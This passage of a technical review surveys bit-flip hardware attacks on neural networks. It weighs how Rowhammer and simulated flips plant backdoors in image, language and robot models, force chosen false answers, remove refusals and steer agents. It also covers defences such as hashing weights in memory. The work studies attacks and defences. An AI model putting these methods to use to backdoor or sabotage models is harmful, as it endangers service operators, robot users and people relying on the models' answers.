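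The attack also depends on how much memory the attacker can test. At the speed Tol and colleagues reported for DDR3, templating 16 gigabytes would take more than eight days. If 37.4 cells per million can flip, one gigabyte would contain about five frames that suit a given bit, compared with 78 in 16 gigabytes. Graphics memory can offer even less choice. *GPUHammer* found only eight flips across four banks of an NVIDIA A6000.

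### Unintended flips on three DDR4 modules

A memory frame that can flip the right bit may also flip others. Yao and colleagues had already found that extra flips weakened DeepHammer. Extra flips do more harm to a backdoor because they can also cause errors on ordinary inputs.

*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common flippable cells are on three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules from different manufacturers. The researchers got past TRR, the modules' built-in Rowhammer defence, with Blacksmith, a tool that searches for irregular hammering patterns. In *BLACKSMITH*, Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues had used such patterns to flip bits on all 40 DDR4 devices they tested. Roy and colleagues profiled about 262,000 frames, or one gigabyte, on each module. The share of frames with flippable cells was 7.1% for SK Hynix, 36.7% for Micron and 60.9% for Samsung.

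They then ran OneFlip on all three, with full-precision models that started at 90.2% accuracy for ResNet-20 and 93.3% for VGG-16.

| Module | ResNet-20 accuracy | ResNet-20 attack success | VGG-16 accuracy | VGG-16 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Little affected | Little affected | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Micron | 77.7% | 83.2% | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| Samsung | 64.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

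Full-precision weights are especially sensitive to stray flips. A page holds 1,024 of these 32-bit weights, and about one stray flip in 32 hits a weight's top exponent bit, which could make the weight extremely large. The attack may target only one bit, but the model also has to keep working after any other flips in the same page frame.

The comparison may understate OneFlip's success rate because Roy and colleagues gave every attack a trigger of the same size in the same corner, whereas OneFlip normally creates a faint pattern that can spread across the image. But clean images contain no trigger, so this difference cannot explain why ResNet-20's accuracy on clean images fell by 26 percentage points on the Samsung module.

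They also reran the method from "Don't Knock!" on quantised models. For VGG-16 on the Micron module, it produced 3,409 flips across 112 pages, or about 30 per page instead of the intended one. Accuracy still averaged about 92% across the modules, which supports the earlier claim that quantised models tolerate stray flips. The flips did more harm to the backdoor, which had a success rate of only about 63%.

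### ROBBIN: designing around every flip

Roy and colleagues avoid the mismatch by mapping the chip before designing the backdoor. For each frame, they record all the bits that flip under hammering. Their attack, ROBBIN, treats these flips as one change to the model, which the attacker can accept or reject only as a whole.

The attack first scores every pairing of a model page with a frame, using gradients to estimate how much the frame's flips would help the backdoor. For each model page, it tests up to 20 of the best-scoring frames by applying each frame's flips separately to a copy of the model in software. It keeps the frame that most increases attack success without pushing accuracy below a set limit. It repeats this for each page until the success rate reaches its target. Unused model pages go on frames without flips.

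The attack worked about equally well on all three memory modules. Its success rate was close to 90% for both ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, in quantised and full-precision versions, and accuracy stayed above 83%. The quantised ResNet-20 lost about five percentage points of accuracy on average, ending at 85.4%, and the quantised VGG-16 lost about two, ending at 91.4%.

The quantised ResNet-20 needed 70 to 86 flips, spread over 13 to 16 pages. ROBBIN makes many more deliberate changes than OneFlip, yet its results vary much less from chip to chip. The attacker has accounted for all of a frame's flips in advance, so a frame with many flips can be an advantage.

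However, each design works on only one memory module, so the attacker must be able to profile the victim's memory and return to the same hardware later. Roy and colleagues assume a long-running service on a fixed cloud or edge machine, which is plausible for a dedicated server but much less so if the provider often moves the service between machines.

ROBBIN also depends on the same bits flipping each time. In *Mayhem* (2023), researchers hammered 64 megabytes of DDR3 memory 100 times and found 1,667 cells that flipped at least once, most of which did not flip reliably. DDR4 was even less consistent. Roy and colleagues report that longer hammering makes the pattern stable, based on ten repetitions on one row of each module. This directly supports their method, but it covers few rows and does not show whether the pattern stays stable over months.

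The researchers ran most of their tests on the small CIFAR-10 images and did not test language models. They also tried a quantised ResNet-50 on ImageNet and reported 97.7% success, with accuracy falling from 88.8% to 84.9%. The 88.8% starting accuracy is well above the 76.1% that Tol and colleagues give for ResNet-50 on the same dataset, so the two papers may have measured accuracy differently.

### What the trigger achieves without any flips

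A 90% success rate can exaggerate the effect of the memory fault, as Roy and colleagues found when they tested a defence. They kept ResNet-20's weights off all the Micron module's vulnerable frames, so the attack could not change the model. Accuracy returned to 91%, but the quantised model still assigned 62% of images with the trigger to the attacker's class, and the full-precision model assigned 49%.

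The trigger was already a fairly effective adversarial example before the flips. It covered about a tenth of the image, and the attacker had optimised it for the target class. In these two cases, the flips raised success by 33 and 41 percentage points. OneFlip's trigger was far less effective by itself on CIFAR-10, so the flip accounted for nearly all of that attack's success.

Keeping models out of vulnerable frames stops the memory part of the attack, but the owner has to map the memory first and then leave those frames unused. On the three modules, this would sacrifice between 7.1% and 60.9% of the tested memory. Roy and colleagues suggest excluding only the frames with the most repeatable flips, which would sacrifice less memory, but they did not test this against an attacker who adapts to it.

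### Checking the copy in memory

Because these backdoors exist only in memory, the defender has to check the weights that the service is actually using.

Wang and colleagues tested such a check in BridgeHammer, which used ROBBIN's design method against models on an integrated GPU. An integrated GPU shares main memory with the processor, so hammering from the processor can corrupt the weights the GPU reads. Across six combinations of model and number format, the attack averaged 88.9% success and 86.3% accuracy, using 70 to 1,701 bit flips.

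The check hashed the weights in memory just before the first inference and compared the hash with a trusted value. It detected the corruption and took between 2.4 and 206 milliseconds for the quantised models. The researchers ran it only once, when the service started, so it would miss an attack made later. A long-running service would have to repeat the check, and the time between checks would limit how long a backdoor could go unnoticed.

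## Language and robot models whose weights are published

DeepHammer and the Rowhammer backdoors require the attacker to know every weight in the model. If a company keeps its model private, the attacker has to steal the weights first, but anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight model. Researchers have since used published weights to attack language models and robot models, mostly by editing bits in software.

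### What a public release gives the attacker

*Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack from start to finish. The attacker asks the victim's service a few questions to work out which model it runs, downloads the same weights, and searches them on their own computer for useful bits to flip. Only the flipping has to happen on the victim's machine. In one of the paper's examples, the altered model consistently favours Coca-Cola over Pepsi in shopping advice.

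An attacker can't always identify the model a system uses. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tested 165 models by asking for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and comparing how often each answer came up. The method named the right model family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. A family can include several sizes and versions, so an attacker who gets the family right may still download the wrong weights. Checking a specific guess worked better, with an error rate of about 7%. Withholding the model's name may not hide its identity. One service sold under a proprietary brand gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model.

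Downloading the weights doesn't help an attacker with placement, however. DeepHammer relied on sharing the victim's own copy of the weight file, and a separately downloaded copy can't replace that.

### What hides the weights again

Companies often change an open model before using it, and each kind of change hides something different.

**Fine-tuning** on private data changes the weights in a way the attacker can't reproduce.

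**Quantisation** changes how the computer stores each weight. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.01 had 01000 as its exponent bits in FP16 but became the integer 3, or 00000011, in 8-bit form. A list of bits to flip in one format is therefore useless for the other. The weights also move to different places in memory. A memory page holds 2,048 weights at 16 bits each and 4,096 at 8 bits, so the 3,000th weight is on the second page in one format and the first page in the other. Quantisation gives little protection if the company uses a standard quantised version, because the attacker can download that too.

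An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a company trains and adds to an open model. If the serving software keeps the adapter separate, the original weights stay unchanged in memory and the attacker still knows them, though the adapter may change the effect of a bit flip. If the software merges the adapter into the model, the weights change as they do in fine-tuning.

The serving format determines where each weight is stored in memory. Serving software may join several layers' weights into one block or split the model across several GPUs, so an attacker may know which weight to change but not where it is stored.

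A company's changes to an open model don't necessarily hide which model it started from. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tests a way to recognise the base model behind fine-tuned and quantised versions.

An attacker who knows only the base model can sometimes sabotage a model derived from it. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, used five search methods to find bits in three open language models that seemed likely to cause damage if flipped, with 64 bits in each list. They then flipped each bit on its own, first in the language model and then at the same place in vision-language models built on it, which can have different weights. With the most damaging list for Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 flips at least halved the original model's accuracy, and 62 or 63 did the same in the derived models. Gemma-2-2B was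 much harder to damage, and even its most damaging list had only five or six such bits in the derived models.

Further training can therefore hide a model's exact weight values without hiding which weights are dangerous. But the evidence covers only simulated bit flips meant to ruin accuracy. Forcing one particular false answer probably depends more closely on the exact values. Wang, Larson and colleagues also converted every model to 8 bits in the same way, so their results don't show that a list of dangerous weights still works after a change of format.

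### TFL: choosing the false answer

*TFL*, which Jingkai Guo, Chaitali Chakrabarti and Deliang Fan published in February 2026, describes an attack meant to make a language model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question while answering everything else normally. Fan also worked on DeepHammer and the 2019 Bit-Flip Attack.

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). TFL searches for flips that make the tokens of the false answer more probable. Like progressive bit search, it adds one flip at a time. It rules out flips that would push a weight outside the normal range for its layer, because these can crash the program. Among the strongest remaining candidates, it favours those that do little harm to the model's performance on a general test. Finding each flip took about seven minutes on a server with two data-centre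 GPUs.

The researchers used two questions. One asked for the first president of the United States, and the false answers were John Adams or William Henry Harrison. The other asked for the highest mountain in the world, and the false answer was Mount Chimborazo. The attack succeeded on all three models they tried, with a total of 3 to 14 flips for both questions. The table gives the 8-bit results, with scores measured after the attack.

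| Model | Flips | Reading (DROP) | Maths (GSM8K) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 56% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 76% | 81% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 62% | 65% | 52% |

Controlling a model's answer takes more bit flips than making the model useless. In the same comparison, an earlier attack reduced the Llama model's scores to zero with only one bit flip.

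The number of flips needed also depends on how probable the false answer is before the attack. Qwen3-8B initially assigned the tokens of "William Henry Harrison" a typical probability of about 1 in 1,800, and one flip was enough to force that answer. "Sakiko", a name unrelated to the question, started at about 1 in 5 million and took eight flips. Forcing unrelated answers to both questions took 32 flips and lowered the reading score to 52%.

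The evidence that TFL leaves other answers intact is limited. Guo and colleagues don't give scores for the undamaged models, so the size of the loss is unclear. General knowledge seems to suffer most. Qwen3-8B scored 62% on TriviaQA after the three flips for the mountain question but 49% after the single flip for the president question, so that one flip probably lowered the score by at least 13 percentage points. For comparison, they also ran a 50-flip attack with a different goal, and the three models scored 19 to 25 points higher on TriviaQA after it than after TFL. They tested TFL on only two questions and don't show whether the false answer persists when the question is reworded.

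The evidence for the physical attack is even weaker. The researchers searched two 4-gigabyte DDR3 modules for flippable cells, using the same type of processor as DeepHammer, and found about 5.5 million. They describe using DeepHammer's approach to place the model in memory and flip the bits, and they mention a test on DDR4. But they don't report how many chosen bits flipped, how many others flipped with them, or what the model answered afterwards. The DDR3 machine had 8 gigabytes of memory, while an 8-billion-weight model needs about 8 gigabytes in 8-bit form and 16 in 16-bit form. The scores therefore almost certainly come from bits edited in software.

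An attacker may still be able to make a few physical flips in the right places. If the 5.5 million cells are spread evenly over all 8 gigabytes, the matching calculation used for backdoors gives about 84 suitable frames for any one bit, but only a 0.3% chance that any frame suits two bits on the same page. TFL's main results could need such a frame because they use flips in the last layer, where each token has its own row of weights. In Qwen3-8B, a row has 4,096 weights and fills about two pages in 16-bit form, so flips that favour the same token could easily land on the same page.

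Unintended flips are the other difficulty, because TFL chooses its bits before looking for suitable memory cells. Wang and colleagues warn against this order in BridgeHammer. In a 16-bit model, about one in 16 unintended flips would hit a weight's top exponent bit, which could ruin an attack that needs the rest of the model to keep working. TFL's simulated attack is therefore plausible on physical hardware with one or two well-separated flips, but its full results are unproven there.

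### Robot models and how they choose a movement

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first bit-flip attack on such models. They assume that the attacker knows all the weights and may share memory with the model on a computer near the robot, and that the memory has no effective error correction (ECC).

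The tests mainly used 8-bit models. In a 16-bit version, ten or more random bit flips produced invalid numbers. In the 8-bit version, 300 random flips changed the robot's movements by only about 0.004, compared with a typical movement of 0.8. As with the image classifiers of 2019, chosen flips did far more damage than random ones.

The number of bit flips the attacker needed depended heavily on the action decoder, the part of the model that produces the movement. OpenVLA-OFT calculates the movement directly, while the original OpenVLA selects each part of it from 256 possible values. π0 and π0.5 use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement over several steps, running the network again at each step.

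| Model | How it produces a movement | Flips that ended all success | Effect of 300 random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Calculates it directly | 1 | Movements almost unchanged |
| OpenVLA | Chooses from 256 values | 3 (from 88% success) | 80% success |
| π0 | Refines random numbers | About 100 (from 70%) | Close to normal |
| π0.5 | Refines random numbers | 300 (from 93%) | 97% success |

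These results come from a simulated robot, with 30 to 50 attempts for most of the measurements. One to five flips made OpenVLA fail completely on each of four sets of tasks. Three flips changed its movement at each step by 0.105, which is less than its typical movement of 0.169, but each error left the robot in a slightly wrong position for the next step, and the errors built up over about 200 steps. The set with the longest tasks needed only one flip, although the undamaged model succeeded at only half of those tasks.

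It is less clear why flow matching needs so many more flips. Repeated refinement may shrink an error before it reaches the arm. When Gao and colleagues disturbed π0's starting numbers, the final movement changed only 16% to 38% as much. They don't treat this as proof, partly because a single flip disturbed π0.5's immediate movements more than π0's, even though π0.5 needed more flips to fail.

The figure of 100 bit flips also depends on the search method. An earlier version of the search looked for flips that changed the movement in any direction, and it needed about 1,000 to stop π0. A new version that pushed every movement in the same direction needed about 100. A better search could lower the number again, so 100 isn't a fixed safety margin.

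Controlling the robot was harder than stopping it. Three flips reversed OpenVLA's gripper command on 99% of recorded steps, but the researchers didn't test this on a complete task. They also tried to plant a backdoor that would act only when a checkerboard pattern appeared in the image. After 10 to 30 flips, the robot failed even without the pattern.

### A real arm with simulated flips

The study includes a test on a real robot arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. The undamaged π0.5 model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. A collaborator edited the model's weights in software to reproduce the effect of flips. With the equivalent of 100 chosen flips, the model failed all 20 attempts, while with 100 random flips it succeeded in 16. The test shows that corrupted weights can make a physical robot fail at its task, but not how an attacker could corrupt them.

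Gao and colleagues studied changes to the stored integers, not the physical delivery of faults, and they write that the range of 100 to 300 flips "is not a deliverability claim". They note that earlier physical attacks had produced enough flips for their cases that need only one to five. Whether an attacker can flip the particular bits still depends on the device, where the model is stored in memory, and which cells can flip.

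This caution is justified, but attacks in the two ranges are not equally realistic. OpenVLA's three most damaging flips were in one early layer, which held about 3% of the model's weights. In a 7-billion-weight model, that is more than 50,000 pages, so the three flips could easily be on separate pages, and finding suitable cells would then be realistic on vulnerable main memory. In the real-arm test, 99 of the 100 changes were in the layer that outputs the movement. In π0.5's standard design, this layer has 32,768 weights, which fill eight pages in 8-bit form. An attacker would need about 12 exact flips on each page, which is practically impossible on any memory in the earlier experiments.

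An attacker would also have to gain access to the robot's computer and reach the working copy of the weights. BridgeHammer showed that bit flips in main memory can affect a model on an integrated GPU, but a robot with a separate graphics card would require a different attack. Many robot computers run only their owner's software, so the attacker might first have to compromise one of those programs.

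Publishing the weights also helps an attacker less with a robot than with a chatbot, because robot owners often fine-tune the model for their own arm and tasks, as the researchers did for the block-and-bowl test. The researchers searched for flips in the exact model they attacked and didn't test whether flips found in a public model would work in a privately trained one. Their results therefore apply most directly to a robot that runs a published model unchanged.

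### Where simulation is reliable and where it isn't

Editing a bit in software gives the weight the same value as a physical flip would, so simulation is a sound way to find out what a known set of flips does to a model. It can't show that an attacker could produce those flips and no others.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents*, studied language models that use other software to carry out tasks. With up to 50 simulated bit flips, they made a shopping agent choose a particular seller when the request contained a trigger word such as "sneakers". This worked in 93% to 99% of cases across six open models. When the trigger appeared only in material that the agent read while working, the success rate ranged from 22% to 94%. The researchers assumed that the attacker could flip any chosen bit.

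In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) changed bits in intermediate results that vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, stores and reuses for requests that begin with the same text. Flips at 13 of the 16 bit positions usually left the answers fluent, even when they changed the wording or facts. The researchers call their results an upper bound, because a real attacker would have to detect that the data is in memory, reach the right block, and flip a bit in it. They offered vLLM's maintainers a patch in April 2026, but the maintainers declined it because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments, a judgement about the attacker's access rather than the damage a flip would do.

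Physical fault attacks have been demonstrated on large models. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) showed that bit flips can remove a language model's refusals, using simulated flips on ten open models and physical Rowhammer flips on five of them, on a GPU with ECC switched off. *JITterFlip* (2026) used one physical flip in main memory to make Qwen3 take 106 seconds instead of 0.85 to return the same answer, but that flip changed program code on the processor's side, not the model's weights.

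## Attacks that do not need the weights

If a company trains its own model and keeps the weights private, an attacker cannot use DeepHammer or TFL to compute which bits to flip. But research since 2019 shows that an attacker can still ruin a model without seeing its weights, and can sometimes plant a backdoor if part of the model is public.

### Flipping bits blindly

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how many of a model's weights are vulnerable to a single bit flip. They counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could remove more than a tenth of the model's accuracy. They flipped bits one at a time, in software, in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. For eight small models they tried every bit. Testing every bit of VGG-16 for ImageNet, which has 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days, so for the ImageNet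 models they tested only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen weights.

In 18 of the 19 models, 40% to 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Every model had at least one weight where a single flip removed over 90% of the accuracy.

The share of vulnerable weights is close to half because these networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, after most layers. Flipping the top exponent bit can make a weight enormous but doesn't change its sign. A huge positive weight dominates everything computed after it, while a huge negative weight usually produces a negative sum, which ReLU turns into zero. When Hong and colleagues used a variant of ReLU that lets negative numbers through, 99% of the weights became vulnerable.

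An attacker does not need to know which weights are vulnerable if enough of them are. In VGG-16, 42% of the sampled weights were vulnerable to a flip of the top exponent bit. Each weight has 32 bits, so a flip at a random position has about a 1.3% chance of hitting one of these bits, and 52 random flips have about an even chance of hitting at least one.

The researchers simulated such an attacker using records of the cells that Rowhammer had flipped in 12 memory set-ups. The attacker knew nothing about the model and could not control where in the victim program's memory the flips landed. Each run allowed up to 300 rounds of hammering, which would take about a minute at the researchers' estimate of 0.2 seconds per row. The attack succeeded in an average of 15.6 of the 25 runs on each set-up, and only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program. Success varied widely with the memory, from 24 of 25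 runs on the most vulnerable set-up to 1 of 25 on the set-up with the fewest useful cells. In that one successful run, a single flip removed 99.9% of the model's accuracy.

An attack counts as successful here if it reduces the model's accuracy by a tenth, a drop that leaves the model far more accurate than guessing. The simulation also kept every flip inside the victim's memory, whereas a careless attacker on a real machine would also flip bits in other programs' memory. Quantisation removed the weakness in LeNet-5, a small digit classifier and the only model on which it was tested. No single flip in the 8-bit version reduced accuracy by a tenth, whereas 49% of the weights in the floating-point version were vulnerable to such a flip. Private weights stored as 8-bit integers therefore still looked fairly safe.

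### When only part of the model is private

Many companies take a public model, freeze most of its layers, and train only the last layers on their own data. Hong and colleagues built classifiers for traffic signs and flowers this way from public versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Every vulnerable weight they found in the frozen layers of the public model was also vulnerable in the private one, as were more than half of those in the retrained layers.

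Frozen layers can also help an attacker with placement. Some systems save memory by merging identical pages that belong to different programs or virtual machines. If the operator has turned merging on, an attacker who loads the public model could share physical memory with the victim's frozen layers, even from another virtual machine, which DeepHammer's method can't do.

*Tossing in the Dark* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes Groan, an attack that uses the public part of a partly private model to plant a backdoor in it. The model has a public encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers describing its features, and a private decoder, which turns those numbers into an answer. The attacker can read the encoder's file, knows what the service is for, and has a few thousand suitable images. They can send queries but see only the predicted label.

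The attacker must predict how a flip in the encoder will change the answers of a decoder they have never seen. In Groan, the attacker sends images to the service, records the labels, and trains a substitute decoder on top of the public encoder to reproduce them. The next batch of queries uses the images the substitute is least certain about, because these lie close to the boundary between two classes and give the most information about its position. The images in the last batch contain a draft of the trigger. The process took 3,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet.

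Groan then alternates between improving the trigger and choosing another bit to flip, and tests both on the substitute. It chooses only bits that match a flippable cell, at most one per page.

| Data | Model | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 11 | 87.7% | 86.7% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 20 | 88.1% | 83.5% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 14 | 88.4% | 84.5% | 91.4% |
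| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 27 | 76.0% | 72.5% | 84.7% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B | 85 | 78.9% | 76.6% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet | ViT-H | 136 | 79.9% | 76.0% | 91.6% |

All six models used 8-bit weights. Much of the result came from choosing the queries carefully. With the same number of random queries on the CIFAR-10 models, success reached at most 67%, and accuracy fell to between 61% and 77%. The trigger covered about a tenth of the image, as ROBBIN's did, but it seems to have done little by itself, since success stayed below 3% in a version of the search that stalled after one or two flips.

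Wang, Tang and colleagues found 80,048 flippable cells in an 8-gigabyte DDR4 module. They found about 3.5 cells per second, so templating took more than six hours. Placement relies on the shared encoder file, much as in DeepHammer, so the owner can block it in the same ways. The owner could also fine-tune the encoder along with the decoder, so that the attacker would no longer have an exact copy of it.

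For language models, *Invisible Hands* (Abumandour et al., 2025) uses a different stand-in, a public model with the same architecture as the victim. It ranks the public model's weights, then flips the bits at the same positions in the victim. It reports over 90% success at steering three 8-bit models, and 100% for LLaMA2-7B. Its definition of a targeted attack is looser than usual, because an attacker without any of the victim's data can't aim at a particular class. The method also requires flipping exact bits, so it has the same matching problem as the white-box attacks.

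### Finding out the architecture

An attacker who does not need the weights usually still needs to know the model's architecture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (*Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, 2025) consider it realistic that an attacker would know it, because most commercial models are built on well-known public designs.

If the model's design is private, the attacker may be able to recover it through a side channel, which is information that leaks through shared hardware. A program on the same machine can record which operations the model runs and how long each takes, then compare the record with measurements of known layers. Abumandour and colleagues cite published attacks of this kind, and others that use a compiled model file or physical access to the device. For language models, they cite methods that identify the model from its answers.

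Identifying a model from its answers is the least dependable of these methods. In the fingerprinting tests described earlier, one-word answers often pointed to the wrong model family, and an attack that depends on the memory layout requires the exact size of every layer. Abumandour and colleagues assume that this step succeeds.

### One flip in a compiled model

PyTorch and similar frameworks read a description of the model and call general-purpose routines to compute each layer. A deep-learning compiler instead translates the model into machine code for a particular processor, so the structure of the network becomes part of the program. Chen and colleagues attacked this code without changing the weights. Their attacker runs an unprivileged process on the same machine as the victim, knows the architecture, and can send ordinary queries, but can't read the victim's files.

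A bit flip in code can do more damage than one in a weight because the processor may run the same instruction for every number a layer computes. In one case the researchers traced by hand, a flip changed which value the program compared when it checked whether a thread (one of several parallel workers) had anything to do. The comparison then gave the same result for every thread, so they all skipped the calculation.

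In another case, the flip shifted the program's output address by two bytes. Each result occupies four bytes, so the next step read half of one number joined to half of an adjacent one. A value of 0.69 was read as about 170 million, and numbers that large dominate the later calculations.

Chen and colleagues examined 16 programs produced by two compilers, TVM and Glow. The programs contained an average of 16,599 bits, about 2% of the code, that could each ruin the model if flipped. Quantisation gave little protection. The three quantised programs had a smaller share of vulnerable bits, but their code was longer, and each still had more than 11,000 such bits.

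Some flips push the model toward particular outputs. A damaged classifier often gives the same answer to every image, and in one ResNet-50 the number of bits that could lock the output to a given class ranged from 67 to 3,192, depending on the class. An image generator trained on handwritten digits produced almost nothing but 1s and 9s after one flip. These flips are cruder than a backdoor because they affect every input. An attacker without the weights also can't be sure which answer a flip will produce before trying it.

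An attacker can find vulnerable bits without the victim's weights by training ten models with the victim's architecture on random noise with random labels. The attacker compiles all ten and keeps only the bits that ruin every model when flipped, which Chen and colleagues call "superbits". Flipping a superbit also ruined the victim about 70% of the time, compared with 2% for randomly chosen bits. Superbits carry over because the compiled programs share the same code and differ only in their weights. Skipping a loop, for example, is harmful with almost any set of trained weights. The search took an average of 41.4 hours per program, but the attacker can reuse the result on any model with the same compiled code.

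The researchers tested the attack on an 8-gigabyte DDR4 module. They templated 256 megabytes of it and found 17,366 flippable cells. Any one fixed bit would have had only about a one-in-four chance of matching a flippable cell, but the attack could use any of thousands of bits. They attacked nine programs five times each, checking the model's answers after every flip. The first flip was enough in 71% of the attacks, and no program crashed. The attacks took 1.4 flips on average, as expected if each flip has a 70% chance of success (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4).

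These results depend on the attacker reproducing the victim's code exactly. Turning off some of TVM's optimisations made one ResNet-50's code 2.6 times as long, so an attacker who guessed the compiler settings wrongly would search the wrong program. The experiments also covered only image models running on an ordinary processor. Abumandour and colleagues note that a substantial share of models run in frameworks such as PyTorch and llama.cpp, which load the model as data and have no compiled copy to attack.

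### One flip in a shared library

Several machine-learning frameworks can use the same library, OpenBLAS, to multiply matrices. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents FrameFlip, an attack on this library. The attacker needs to know which library the victim uses but nothing about the model, not even its architecture.

The library contains 65,913 branch instructions, at which the program chooses between two paths. On common processors, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by one bit, so flipping that bit can reverse the choice and still leave a valid instruction. The researchers wrote a tool that reverses the branches in the library's matrix-multiplication function one by one and measures the effect on a model's accuracy, to find a flip that does severe damage without causing a crash or warning.

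On a computer with DDR4 memory, FrameFlip reduced the accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers from 72–76% to zero. The accuracy of two traffic-sign classifiers fell from over 92% to 0.71%, which is worse than random guessing.

The attack is easier to notice because it does not depend on a particular model. As Yan and colleagues point out in the ObfusBFA paper, the flip corrupts every neural network that runs on top of the library. An operator who sees several services fail together has a strong hint that the library is at fault. FrameFlip also requires the victim to load OpenBLAS as a separate shared file. If the developer builds the library into the program, the attacker cannot locate the right bit in the victim's memory.

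The attacks on compiled models and on shared libraries leave the weights intact, so a check that hashes the weights in memory, like the one in the BridgeHammer tests, would not detect them.

### CoarseHammer and the numbers that stay at high precision

CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, instead targets the small groups of numbers that quantised models keep at high precision. In image and speech models, these are mainly biases, stored as 32-bit integers. In language models, they are mainly normalisation weights, which rescale the signal between layers and are stored in floating point.

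Biases need the extra bits because a layer multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs, adds up the products in a 32-bit total, and stores the bias in the same fine units as that total. If one step of the weights is 0.004 and one step of the inputs is 0.02, one step of the bias is 0.004 × 0.02 = 0.00008. Flipping the bias bit worth 2²⁰ steps then changes the bias by about 84, whereas flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight in the same layer changes that weight by at most about 0.5.

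The size of that change doesn't depend on the bias's original value, so the attacker doesn't need to know that value. The direction of the flip also matters little, because a large shift either way can disrupt the layer. A bias applies at every position in an image, which spreads the error. In ResNet-18, a typical flip in a high-precision number changed 54% of the model's intermediate values by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in an 8-bit weight.

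CoarseHammer therefore accepts a flip in any bit of these groups. Abumandour and colleagues tested it on six image and speech models and four language models, with 1,000 simulated runs for each. They first assumed ideal placement, meaning that every bit the attack selects flips. Within 32 flips, at least 89.8% of runs reduced the image and speech models to guessing. Within 64 flips, at least 81.5% of runs did the same to the language models, and for one model every run succeeded. The median successful run needed 14 flips for the hardest image model, ResNet-50, and 24 for the hardest language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Language models need more flips because flipping many of the bits in a floating-point number hardly changes its value.

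By contrast, flipping up to 64 bits chosen at random from all the parameters barely changed the median accuracy of most models, because over 90% of the bits in every model belong to the quantised weights.

An attack that can use any bit depends far less on how many memory cells can be flipped. DeepHammer and the 2019 Bit-Flip Attack had failed in a simulated memory with 0.01 flippable cells per million bits. In that memory, the probability of at least one useful flip was about 95% or more for each of the six image and speech models, compared with 0.26% for one exact bit. CoarseHammer reduced the models to guessing in up to 84% of runs. B3FA, an attack designed for partial knowledge, never did, even when the attacker knew 90% of the weight bits.

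The older attacks do better if success requires losing only a tenth of the accuracy. By that standard, DeepHammer beat CoarseHammer in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and memory.

### The run on a real server

The physical test used an Intel server with two 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules protected by TRR. Linux varies the layout of a program's memory each time it starts, so the attacker can't know exactly which page will hold a bias. But PyTorch requests memory in an order that depends only on the sizes and types of the model's numbers. The attacker can rehearse with a dummy model of the same shape and random weights, learn roughly when PyTorch will request memory for the important pages, and have vulnerable pages ready then.

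The attacker prepared 32 vulnerable pages and hammered all of them without knowing what each one held. The table gives the median accuracy after the attack. The guessing level is the accuracy from always giving the most common answer in the test set.

| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Guessing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 11.1% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
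| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | Visual Wake Words | 85.4% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| DS-CNN | Spoken commands | 92.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
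| Phi-4-Mini | Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

DenseNet-121 received an average of 2.5 useful flips per run, and the language models received about 125 to 130 because their normalisation weights fill whole pages. Flips that landed elsewhere in the program's memory crashed the image and speech models in fewer than 3% of runs and never crashed the language models.

This is strong evidence for the attack on vulnerable DDR4, but it doesn't confirm the results for resistant memory, because flippable cells were about 3,700 times as common in the server's memory as at the lowest simulated rate.

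### Fine-tuning and two defences

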